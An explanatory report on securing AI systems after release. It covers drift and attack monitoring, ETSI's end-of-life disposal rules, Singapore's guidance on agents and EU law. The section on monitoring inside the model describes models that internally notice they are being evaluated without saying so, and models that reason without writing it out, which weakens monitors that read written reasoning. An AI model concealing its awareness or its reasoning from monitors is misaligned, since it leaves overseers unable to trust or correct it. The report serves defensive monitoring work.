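A widely used rule of thumb from credit scoring treats an index under 0.1 as little change and one over 0.25 as a large change. The chatbot would pass, even though the share of refund questions has doubled. If that share rose to 30%, with other questions at 70%, the index would reach 0.27. If refunds are where the chatbot makes its expensive mistakes, the retailer would want to know well before the index triggers an alert. The thresholds are conventions, so an operator should set its own according to what a mistake in each bin costs.

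The index has two other weaknesses. It is undefined when a bin's expected share is zero, so the analyst has to substitute a small number before the formula can handle a completely new kind of question, which is among the things an operator most wants to notice. It also measures only the mix of inputs, so somebody has to check a sample of answers to find out whether they are correct. The chatbot might answer every one of the extra refund questions correctly, or it might start getting delivery questions wrong while the mix stays the same.

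### Looking for rare attacks

Attacks are harder to monitor than drift because they are rare among ordinary requests. Suppose the chatbot receives a million requests, 10 of them malicious, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. It will catch about 10 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

If an analyst spends five minutes on each alarm, the whole batch takes about 84 hours. That is manageable if the million requests arrive over a year, but not if they arrive every day. A detector that caught every attack would help little, because nearly all the work comes from harmless requests. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

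A second detector can cut the 1,000 false alarms to 10 if it wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless requests that reach it. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since a customer who writes "ignore my last instruction" may well set off both. The 99% figure may also be unreliable, because whoever measured it could only use known attacks.

The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate also depends on how it responds to alarms. The retailer might ask flagged customers to log in again before they see any order details. This would mildly annoy about 1,000 innocent people in a million, and no analyst would need to review the alarms. Locking those people's accounts would disrupt them more, so the retailer could tolerate fewer false alarms.

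### Monitoring inside the model

Most monitoring covers a model's inputs and outputs. ETSI's European Standard also recommends that organisations monitor internal states "where this could better enable them to address security threats". This wording is slightly less subjective than that of the earlier technical specification, which left organisations to do so where they "feel" it could help.

For the fraud-detection company, the guide suggests tracking how much weight the model gives to factors such as location and type of merchant. If the weight given to location suddenly drops, fraudsters may have begun to disguise where they are, or someone may have tampered with the model. The chatbot's operator does no such tracking, because another company runs the model and its own logs are enough.

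For language models, the internal states of most interest are activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as the long lists of numbers a model computes between receiving words and producing them. People can't read activations directly, so researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, have been translating them into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry much of the information in the original numbers.

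In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method helped reveal cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being evaluated but didn't mention this in its output. A monitor that read only the output would have missed them. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, and the researchers used other methods to check their findings.

The need for such methods seems to be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors that read the written reasoning will catch less.

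Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. False alarms are a problem for these monitors too, because they still have to find a handful of bad cases among millions of ordinary ones.

The retailer also cannot do any of this itself with a rented model, because it has no access to the activations. It can only ask its supplier what monitoring they do. An operator that runs an open model on its own machines has more options, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and ready-made translators for several popular open models.

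### What practitioners find difficult

In a broader NIST report on why monitoring is hard, Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants. They sorted monitoring into six kinds and listed the difficulties people raised about each.

| Kind of monitoring | Difficulties |
|---|---|
| Functionality: does it still work as intended? | Comparing models systematically; setting baselines and thresholds; detecting drift; finding reliable correct answers to check against; tracking over long periods |
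| Operations: is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines; indirect costs, such as human labour |
| Human factors: how do people and the system interact? | Little research on feedback between people and AI; limited knowledge of who users are, what they intend and how they behave; unused telemetry (usage data that the system sends back); the burden of collecting feedback |
| Security: can it withstand attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour, including behaviour that changes under observation |
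| Compliance: does it follow the rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service; complicated and changing policies |
| Large-scale impacts: what does it do to people widely? | Measuring benefits; recording harms spread thinly over many people; following open models after release |

Other difficulties apply to every kind of monitoring. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods, and a measure designed for one use often doesn't suit another. Operators can't see inside models they don't control, and companies have few incentives to share information about incidents. Suppliers release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Monitoring also requires money, computing power, and staff whom many organisations struggle to hire.

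Principle 12 of the ETSI standard recommends looking for "unexpected behaviour", which requires a baseline of expected behaviour. Workshop participants said they didn't know how to set one, and they were also unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly. User feedback is of limited help, because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

The list shows what practitioners complain about, but not how common or serious each problem is. The organisers took notes but made no recordings. The workshops and papers date from before July 2025, so the report probably understates the problems with agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves using other software. The shortage of agreed methods probably still exists, and it may be one reason why most of Principle 12 is only recommended.

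### What Singapore asks for agents

Principles 11 and 12 don't mention agents, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* is specifically about them. This voluntary guidance supplements the agency's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. The agency released the final text on 17 June 2026, after a public consultation that closed at the end of December 2025. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the guidance doesn't cover AI safety, fairness, or the use of AI to commit cyberattacks.

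Baker McKenzie identifies two main risks. An agent may take a "rogue action", meaning an unintended or harmful one, or an attacker may manipulate it into disclosing sensitive data, as in the order-revealing trick. Rogue actions become serious for the retailer if it lets the chatbot issue refunds, because a mistake then costs money immediately.

The agency wants system owners to assess how much autonomy an agent has and to check each step of its workflow for points where an attacker could interfere. They then identify the risks of each capability and add controls for them. For a refund agent, the retailer would trace a request from the customer's message to the order lookup, the decision and the payment. The retailer might let the agent pay refunds of up to £20 on its own and send larger ones to an employee.

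The recommended controls include continuous logging and monitoring, human oversight, access restrictions, and checks on inputs and outputs. Owners should also reassess whether their controls are adequate as AI capabilities develop and after significant changes to the system. ETSI gives similar advice on retesting, but addresses its recommendation on major updates to Developers rather than system owners. For example, an owner who connects an unchanged model to a payment system has made a significant change, even though there is no model update to test.

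### Rich logs and private conversations

Customers tell a shop's chatbot where they live, what they bought and sometimes why they need a refund. A full log of these conversations would be the best evidence after an attack, but it would also attract attackers. Rao and colleagues list the threat to privacy and security as a separate barrier to monitoring.

Under ETSI's approach, the chatbot's operator stores only metadata, encrypts it, restricts who can read it and deletes it on schedule. This protects customers but weakens investigations. The metadata would show that one session sent 400 messages in an hour, but not whether they contained the order-revealing trick. Without the message text, an analyst sorting through a thousand alarms couldn't tell the real attacks from the false ones.

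The NIST report cites research showing that metadata, such as the times and details of an agent's activities, could help an outsider identify the agent's user, even when the agent's identifier reveals nothing. Automatic removal of personal information can miss sensitive subject matter because the detectors look for things like names and numbers.

Another option is aggregation, in which software summarises patterns across many conversations and staff see only the summaries. Anthropic's Clio tool works this way. Rao and colleagues describe the drawback as a trade-off between privacy and detail. Aggregation works well for detecting drift, because a rise in refund questions will show up in a summary. It is much less suitable for finding 10 attacks in a million requests, because any summary is likely to omit them.

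An operator can also keep some material longer than the rest. The retailer could delete ordinary conversations after a few days and keep only those that its detector flags. In the example above, that means keeping about 1,010 conversations in a million, or 0.1%, if each request is a separate conversation. But the retailer would lose its records of any attacks the detector missed. If someone used the trick in March and it became public in June, the retailer would already have deleted the March conversations that were not flagged.

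The most useful record for the retailer may be a log of the chatbot's actions. ETSI's requirement to log system actions would cover a list of the orders the chatbot looked up in each session and the customer who was logged in. If a session retrieves someone else's order, the retailer has evidence of a leak without keeping the conversation. It could keep the list for a year with much less risk to customers than keeping transcripts for that long, and search it again whenever a new attack becomes known. The list wouldn't reveal an attack that makes the chatbot write something harmful without using the database, so the retailer would still need to keep some text for a short time.

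The supplier is best placed to fix a flaw in the model, but the evidence is in the retailer's logs. Privacy law may forbid the retailer from sharing personal data without consent, and companies' privacy commitments to business customers can also prevent sharing. The retailer can sometimes avoid this problem by reproducing the attack with invented customers and orders and sending the supplier that version.

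## What the standards require when data and models are disposed of

Principle 13 of the ETSI standard applies when the retailer changes supplier after three years and switches its chatbot off. It contains two requirements. Provision 5.5.1-1 covers organisations that transfer or share ownership of training data or a model, and provision 5.5.1-2 covers those that decommission a model or system. Both require the Developer or operator to involve Data Custodians and dispose of the material securely.

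Principle 13, on end of life, received much less public scrutiny than the other 12. In the UK's 2024 consultation, between 83% and 90% of respondents supported each principle in the draft, but the draft had no end-of-life principle. The idea came up in answers to an open question about omissions. Of the 100 people and organisations that answered it, half thought something was missing, and 48 explained what. The UK government lists end of life among the "less commonly cited" themes, meaning those that fewer than 15% of respondents to a question mentioned. If that percentage refers to the 48 who gave explanations, at most seven of them asked for end-of-life rules.

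The wording barely changed when the UK government's Code became a European standard. The government wrote that disposal "will protect AI security issues that may transfer" between systems, and ETSI added the missing "against" without changing the substance. ETSI lists relevant publications at the start of most principles but not this one, so readers have to consult the guide for references on topics such as how to clean storage media.

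### Whose copies to delete after a transfer

If the retailer sells its garden-furniture business along with the fine-tuned chatbot, Provision 5.5.1-1 requires the retailer to "securely dispose of these assets", meaning the training data and model whose ownership it is transferring. Read literally, the provision would require the retailer to destroy the data and model it has just sold.

A more sensible reading is that each party deletes whatever the deal doesn't entitle it to keep, such as earlier versions, test copies and files left on a transfer server. The drafters probably meant this, though nothing in the text confirms it. Requiring the retailer to hand over a copy and then delete its own would make sense for a sale, but the provision also covers shared ownership, and two companies that share a model presumably both expect to keep it.

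The stated purpose makes the provision harder to interpret. ETSI explains that disposal protects against security issues that can pass from one "AI system instantiation" to another. If a poisoned conversation has planted a hidden weakness in the retailer's model, the buyer's copy has the same weakness, and deleting the retailer's copy doesn't remove it. Someone would have to inspect the model before the handover. ETSI's guide gives a different reason for the provision: to stop outsiders from recovering data and intellectual property. Deleting the retailer's leftover copies does serve that purpose.

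The guide's examples do not specify whose copies to delete. The chatbot's operator defines procedures for "transferring or deleting" its fine-tuning datasets, with Data Custodians approving each step. An organisation that followed this example could transfer a dataset and delete nothing. The retailer and its buyer should therefore agree in the sale contract which copies the retailer will delete and by when. The buyer would want to check that its own copy works before the retailer deletes anything.

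### Whether "applicable data" includes the model

Under provision 5.5.1-2, an organisation that decommissions a model or system must securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". ETSI doesn't define "applicable", and the phrase doesn't mention model weights. Elsewhere the standard distinguishes data from models, for example when it requires protection for confidential "training data or model weights". On a strict reading, the retailer could delete its conversations and system prompt, keep the fine-tuned weights and still comply.

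The broader reading is better because the title of Principle 13 refers to "data and model disposal", and the weights may have memorised some of the conversations the retailer is deleting. Two of the guide's four examples also support it. The fraud-detection company deletes its historical transactions, model weights and configurations. The small developer of the open-access legal model deletes its training and test data, intermediate model versions and any models it never released.

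The example closest to the retailer's case is less complete. The chatbot's operator deletes conversation logs, prompts and configurations, and Data Custodians verify that the fine-tuning data has been deleted. The example doesn't mention the fine-tuned model, which may still be on the supplier's servers.

In an annex to the guide, ETSI goes further than any of these examples. It comments that a retired AI system must be impossible to reinstate, and ties this to the requirements of data protection and privacy law. This wording could mean either that the shutdown must comply with those laws or that nobody should be able to bring the system back lawfully. ETSI adds that a system containing personal data may need a way to delete part of the data and update the model at a user's request, which is technically much harder than deleting everything.

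The annex, like the rest of the guide, isn't binding. If it were, the retailer would have to delete every copy of the fine-tuned weights, including backups. This would at most prevent that particular fine-tuned version from returning, because the retailer could still write a new system prompt and rent the same base model again the next day.

The duty to "involve" Data Custodians is also vague. In the guide, custodians approve some deletions beforehand and verify others afterwards. Approval prevents someone from destroying records the organisation needs, and verification catches copies that someone missed. The retailer is the Data Custodian for its own customer data, so it could meet the requirement by consulting itself. It would be better for one employee to approve the deletion list and another to check the results.

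Both provisions apply only when an organisation "decides" to transfer or decommission something, and neither sets a deadline. If nobody at the retailer formally retires an old model, it can stay on a server for years without a clear breach of Principle 13. The same gap could matter when a company collapses before deciding what to do with its models.

### Why disposal depends on the asset inventory

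An organisation can't delete copies of data or models that it doesn't know about. Provision 5.2.1-1 requires Developers, Data Custodians and operators to maintain a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how those assets depend on and connect to one another. ETSI places this rule under secure development, but it also matters for disposal, because an organisation that starts its inventory only when it shuts the system down will probably miss some assets.

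The dependencies are most useful when only part of a system must be deleted. Suppose the retailer must remove a batch of conversations from March. The batch went into its second fine-tuning dataset, which was used to train versions 2 and 3 of the model, and an employee later copied version 3 to a test server. If the inventory records those links, the retailer can trace the batch to both versions and the test server. With only file names, the retailer would have to guess which versions were trained on the batch, or delete every version.

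In the guide, ETSI suggests that a chatbot's inventory cover each customised version, the training datasets, software libraries and APIs, and the components that look up documents for the model. This list is a good start but omits logs, caches, backups and credentials. For the fraud-detection company, ETSI suggests a register of each model's version, source, training data and retraining. A retailer that fine-tunes a rented model needs both kinds of entry.

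Cryptographic hashes can help find stray copies. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and Developers must already publish hashes of the model components they share so that recipients can check them. The retailer could compute hashes of its own model files and search its servers for files with matching hashes. This would find renamed copies but not copies compressed to run on smaller machines, because any change to a file's contents changes its hash.

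### Everything to delete when one chatbot closes

ETSI doesn't provide a full list of what to delete, so it helps to draw one up for the retailer. Suppose the retailer fine-tuned its model three times on the supplier's servers. Each time, the training software saved four checkpoints (snapshots of the weights partway through training) as well as the finished model. That makes 15 model files, of which customers used only three. In the final year, the retailer also let the chatbot issue small refunds and keep information about customers between conversations.

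| Item | Who may hold copies | What to delete | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test sets | Retailer, its data scientists, supplier | All conversation text | A description of each set: source, dates, size, hash |
| Checkpoints | Supplier; retailer, if it exported them | All 12 | A list of their names and deletion dates |
| Finished fine-tuned models | Supplier, retailer's test servers | All three, unless a dispute requires one | Version history; an archived model if needed |
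| System prompt and settings | Retailer's code repository, contractors | Working copies and old versions | A log of changes; the final text if a dispute may turn on it |
| Embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of documents, for searching) | Retailer's database host | The embeddings and the search index | The original help pages, which the website still uses |
| Conversation logs | Retailer, customer-service and analytics contractors | The text of ordinary conversations | Metadata for its set period; conversations tied to open complaints or incidents |
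| Caches (temporary copies that speed up a service) | Web host, retailer's servers | Everything | Nothing |
| Backups | Backup provider | Every copy of the items above | Backups of the records the retailer is keeping |
| Supplier's logs and uploaded files | Supplier, its cloud host | Whatever the contract or law entitles the retailer to have deleted | The supplier's written confirmation |
| Agent memory | Retailer, agent software provider | Notes about customers and past tasks | Records of the refunds paid |
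| Credentials | Retailer, supplier, payment service | Passwords and access keys, after cancelling them | The date of each cancellation |

The order database isn't on the list because the retailer still needs it to run the shop. The retailer only has to cut the chatbot's access to it. The supplier also doesn't have to delete its base model, which it rents to other customers.

The retailer should first cut the chatbot's access to the order database and the payment service, because an abandoned chatbot that can still pay refunds is the greatest danger on the list. Next, it should export the records it wants to keep. It can then delete the datasets, checkpoints and models on the supplier's servers and get written confirmation of the deletion. It should cancel its account with the supplier only after that, or it may lose the access it needs to delete the files.

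Some copies will outlast the shutdown. If backups expire after 30 days, a conversation that the retailer deletes on the day of the shutdown may survive in a backup for another month. Someone has to make sure nobody restores it in the meantime. If the retailer adopts the one-year period for chat metadata from ETSI's guide, the last entries expire a year after the chatbot's last conversation. In another of the guide's examples, the chatbot's operator deletes "all conversation logs" on decommissioning. The two examples are compatible only if this means the text of the conversations and not the metadata.

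The code repository is easier to overlook. The guide recommends Git, a widely used program for tracking changes to files, for the chatbot's conversation flows and training datasets. Git keeps old versions, so a dataset deleted from the current version remains in the history and in every copy a programmer has made. To delete it fully, the retailer would have to rewrite the history and replace those copies. It could avoid this by storing the datasets elsewhere and recording only their names and hashes in Git.

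The retailer depends most on others when disposing of the files its supplier holds. ETSI recommends that cloud contracts support compliance with "the above requirements", but this provision is in Principle 6, so it doesn't literally cover the disposal rules in Principle 13. The guide gives a more useful example, in which a chatbot's developers leave a model provider that refuses to put its data handling in the contract and choose one whose terms cover encryption, retention, limited logging and a ban on retraining with customers' data. Such terms are best negotiated before signing, since a retailer that is about to leave has little bargaining power.

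### How other frameworks treat the end of life

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more weight on choosing between destruction and archiving. The current edition of its *Machine learning principles* says that at the end of a model's life, owners should review whether the disposal instructions in its metadata are still appropriate and lawful, and that the disposal method should suit the sensitivity of the material. The NCSC considers secure disposal especially important for models on devices outside controlled environments. For example, if the retailer had put a small version of its chatbot on tablets in its shops, it would have to collect or wipe every tablet. The NCSC also encourages owners to share what they learned about security incidents, a step ETSI doesn't mention under Principle 13.

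Singapore's cyber security agency has a shorter rule. Its *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* calls for secure and proper disposal of "data and model artefacts", which covers the checkpoints and fine-tuned copies that ETSI's wording leaves in doubt. Organisations should follow the relevant industry standards or regulations when they dispose of training data and models, according to JD Supra's *Singapore Cybersecurity Agency Publishes Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*. The Companion Guide collects practical controls from industry and academia. In *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024), the agency describes it as "not prescriptive" and promises to keep updating it.

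The OECD summarises the end-of-life stage in Singapore's guidelines as "ensuring proper data and model disposal", which is almost identical to the title of Principle 13 of the UK Code. Singapore published its guidelines in October 2024, three months before the UK Code, and the UK government said it wanted to align with other international efforts. It didn't name Singapore, so the similarity suggests, but doesn't prove, that the UK drew on Singapore's guidelines.

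*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published in April 2024, advises organisations to plan for automatic and irretrievable deletion of components such as training models and cryptographic keys whenever a process that exposes them finishes. Under this advice, the retailer would delete a test copy of its model as soon as the test ended, and would have fewer copies to find three years later. ETSI's guide cites this document on storing weights safely, but not on disposal.

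Of the government frameworks, Australia's has the most detailed procedure. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), written for federal agencies, covers decommissioning in statements 40 to 42. Under *Statement 40*, an agency must set out which components it will shut down, reuse or repurpose, and why. It must also analyse how the closure will affect its operations and legal obligations, then tell employees, partners and users the schedule and reasons, and help them find alternatives. ETSI has no equivalent requirement, but in the guide's platform example the operator notifies customers before closing a public service and deletes their uploaded data when the notice period ends.

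The Digital Transformation Agency's Statement 41 covers shutdown. Agencies must keep compliance records, disable resources that only the AI system uses, wipe servers and storage devices, and end cloud services without leaving data behind. Shared components need separate treatment, because wiping a server that also runs the payroll would disrupt the payroll. Statement 42 covers final documentation and reporting. For AI agents, a Digital Transformation Agency addendum also requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs. Only the Australian rules explicitly cover the memory that the retailer's refund agent has built up.

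Even so, ETSI's rule is broader in one respect. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*, these three statements cover retiring an entire production system, not retiring a dataset or model during the system's life. ETSI's provision covers "a model and/or system", so it also applies when the retailer replaces one fine-tuned version with another while the chatbot stays online. The Australian requirements are also less binding than their repeated "must" suggests. IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework* reports that agencies are only "encouraged" to begin applying the standard.

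Private-sector controls can add outside checks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, bases its AI controls on an older set for cloud services, which calls for data to be unrecoverable by any forensic means after disposal. Its *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* describes audit policies that cover model development from the selection of training data to testing and governance, but doesn't list retirement among the activities covered. A retailer that relies on its supplier's audit should therefore ask whether the auditor checked deletion.

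All these frameworks call for secure disposal, and most explicitly include the model as well as the data. They differ more on what to keep and whom to tell. The retailer could use the Australian statements to organise its shutdown, but it would still need its own inventory to identify the model files, because statement 41 lists servers, storage devices and cloud services but not checkpoints or weights.

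### Keeping enough to recover and explain

Backups made while a system is running add to the copies its operator has to delete later. In ETSI's guide, the chatbot's operator backs up its prompts, embeddings and access details, and the large-model platform keeps copies of weights, fine-tuning checkpoints and training data, so that they can restore a known good state after an attack.

Recovery and disposal conflict most when one model replaces another. After launching version 3, the retailer may regard version 2 as retired, and must then delete its data and configuration. But version 2 is the obvious fallback if version 3 starts giving customers the wrong refunds. ETSI requires deletion and only recommends keeping a restorable state, so a retailer that applied the rules mechanically would delete its fallback.

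The retailer can avoid this by keeping version 2 in reserve for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, before decommissioning it. The wording allows this because the deletion duty begins only when an organisation decides to decommission. The retailer should record the end date in its inventory when it launches version 3, so that the reserve period does not become permanent.

Audit trails are easier to reconcile with deletion. Developers must document the operation and lifecycle management of their models, datasets and prompts, but they can do so without keeping the material itself. For each training set, the retailer could record its source, dates, number of conversations and hash, and who approved its deletion. It should avoid hashing customers' details individually, since anyone can reverse the hash of a phone number by trying every possible number.

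A description isn't always enough to defend a decision. The log of the chatbot's actions will probably resolve a dispute over one refund. But if a group of customers alleges that the chatbot systematically refused people who wrote in poor English, an investigator may want to run the old model on matched requests, which requires the weights. The NCSC therefore asks owners to consider whether they will need the weights.

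That advice conflicts with the annex to ETSI's guide, because anyone who archives a working model can reinstate it. The NCSC's approach seems better for systems that make consequential decisions about people, if the owner limits the archive. The retailer could encrypt one copy of the final model, store it offline, give access to two named people and set a deletion date. It should treat the copy as a security risk until then. If the model was a chatbot that only answered questions about opening hours, the retailer should delete it, because an archive would carry risk for little benefit.

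### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-access model can't dispose of the copies it has released. If 5,000 people have downloaded the legal model, some will have fine-tuned it, compressed it or passed it on. ETSI doesn't specify whether Principle 13 is among the provisions that are "less applicable" to open-source models. The guide's disposal example covers only what remains under the developer's control, not the released weights.

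The developer can still remove the model from its download page, mark it as withdrawn and explain why. Publishing hashes of the withdrawn files would help users check whether they have an affected version. Revoking the licence is less promising, because some common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable. Even where the developer could revoke the licence, it would have no practical way to make users delete their copies.

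Withdrawing a model also causes problems for legitimate users. A law firm restoring its system after an attack, for example, may find the original files gone. If a model is merely old, the developer may do better to leave the files online with a clear warning that updates have ended. If the model turns out to reproduce confidential documents, the developer should take it down anyway, since this at least slows the spread of new copies.

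If the law firm adopts the standard and fine-tunes the model on its casework, Principle 13 applies to the firm's version. The firm can delete its casework, fine-tuned weights and local backups even if thousands of other copies of the original model remain.

The best time for the original developer to protect its training data is before release. ETSI recommends that Developers check whether a model's outputs allow users to reverse engineer non-public training data. A Developer that skips this check can later take a hosted model offline, but if the model is open-access, deleting the training data after release won't remove data memorised in weights that users have already downloaded.

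## Which duties after release are binding law

ETSI's standard binds only organisations that adopt it or accept it in a contract, but several statutes apply regardless. In December 2026, the most important one for the retailer's chatbot is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The EU AI Act's main duties for systems in service don't start until December 2027, and most of them wouldn't apply to a shopping chatbot. The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, but it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that exists only on a website.

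Each statute has its own names for the parties. Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system (or has one developed) and releases it under its own name, and a deployer uses it professionally. A retailer that builds a chatbot on a rented model is probably both provider and deployer of the chatbot, and its supplier is the provider of the model. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller of its customers' conversations, and the supplier is normally its processor. If the supplier also trains its own models on those conversations, it becomes a controller too.

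### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties after release concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. A chatbot that answers questions about orders is not on the list. The Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the fraud-detection company in ETSI's guide would probably not have these duties either. The guide's hiring chatbot would be high-risk if it filters or ranks applicants.

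The provider of such a hiring chatbot will have to give the employer instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, known risks, expected lifetime and required maintenance, including software updates. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the system to help make decisions about them, even if they never type anything into it.

Both companies must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The provider must keep its technical documentation for 10 years after it puts the system on the market. These minimum periods apply only to high-risk systems, so the AI Act sets none for the retailer's chatbot.

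The monitoring duty is stricter than ETSI's. The provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, whereas ETSI only recommends such analysis. The employer must monitor the chatbot according to the instructions, and must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears dangerous.

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

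### Why the high-risk duties have not started yet

These duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the core rules on high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety legislation, such as medical devices.

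The main reason was that the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline was last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but following ETSI's EN 304 223 doesn't create that presumption.

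The rules on monitoring plans and incident reports are in a different chapter of the Act, which the amending regulation did not postpone, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems was postponed. The sensible reading is that nobody has to file incident reports before December 2027. The Commission's deadline of 2 September 2027 for publishing its guidance and template for monitoring plans fits this reading.

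Even then, many systems will be exempt. A company that sells the first copy of its hiring chatbot in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without a monitoring plan. The high-risk rules will apply to the chatbot only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception, and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

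This exemption spares companies from redesigning products they have already sold, but it is badly suited to duties after release because an old system needs monitoring at least as much as a new one. The exemption also gives a provider some reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the system safer, though an ordinary security patch is unlikely to count as a significant change.

The retailer already has one duty under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that interact directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The duty does not cover where the conversations go or how the chatbot fails.

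### Providers of the most capable models

The supplier may have heavier duties than the retailer. The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and the strictest rules in it cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning such a model on a few thousand conversations won't make the retailer its provider. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses about a third or more of the computing power used to train the original.

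Providers in this group must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. They must also track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

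The Act requires these reports "without undue delay", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. A provider that has signed the Code's safety and security chapter sends its first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The provider updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days after that. It keeps the records for at least five years.

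The Code is voluntary, and signing it doesn't create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. A provider can stay out of the Code and argue that a different timetable also avoids undue delay, but it would have to persuade the AI Office.

### Keeping records and deleting them

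The AI Act has much more on keeping material than on deleting it. It contains no general duty to dispose of a model or its training data when a system is retired. One of its few deletion rules covers sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, that a company uses to find and correct bias. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Originally, only providers of high-risk systems had permission to use sensitive data this way. The amending regulation extended that permission to other providers and deployers, with the same deletion rule.

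The same regulation lets the AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep any data and documents it needs to check compliance. A company that receives such an order during a shutdown would have to stop deleting the material the order covers.

The Code of Practice comes closer to ETSI's end-of-life principle. Under it, signatories protect a model's weights until they publish them for download or securely delete them. A signatory can't leave a retired model's weights on a poorly guarded server, but it can keep them indefinitely if it continues to protect them.

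### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that manufacturers supply on the EU market. It also covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed the processing software or took responsibility for its design. A retailer's chatbot on an ordinary website is a service, so the Act probably doesn't cover it. If the retailer puts the chatbot in a shopping app that customers install, the app is a product and the retailer is its manufacturer, even if the app is free.

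It is less clear whether the rented model behind the app counts as part of the product. The supplier developed it for thousands of customers, so it is hard to argue that it was developed under the retailer's responsibility. The code the retailer wrote to connect the model to the order database much more clearly counts, and the flaw that the order-revealing trick exploits is probably in that code.

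It is unclear whether downloadable models count as software under the Act, which defines software as computer code, because weights are numbers. A model packaged with the program that runs it is easier to classify. In that case, the small developer of the open-access legal model might be a manufacturer, since the Act can treat paid support as commercial activity if the price exceeds costs. The rules are more lenient for developers of this size, and regulators can't fine them merely for missing the 24-hour deadline for a first warning.

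Under the part of the Cyber Resilience Act already in force, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists three stages: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month.

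Manufacturers send all of this through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and it reaches both ENISA and a national incident response team. The duty currently falls on manufacturers, so the instruction to "all entities" on NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page is too broad. Organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, which the Act calls stewards, will also have to report to the extent that they take part in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). Their duty should begin on 11 December 2027 with the bulk of the Act, because the article that contains it isn't among those ComplexDiscovery lists as starting earlier.

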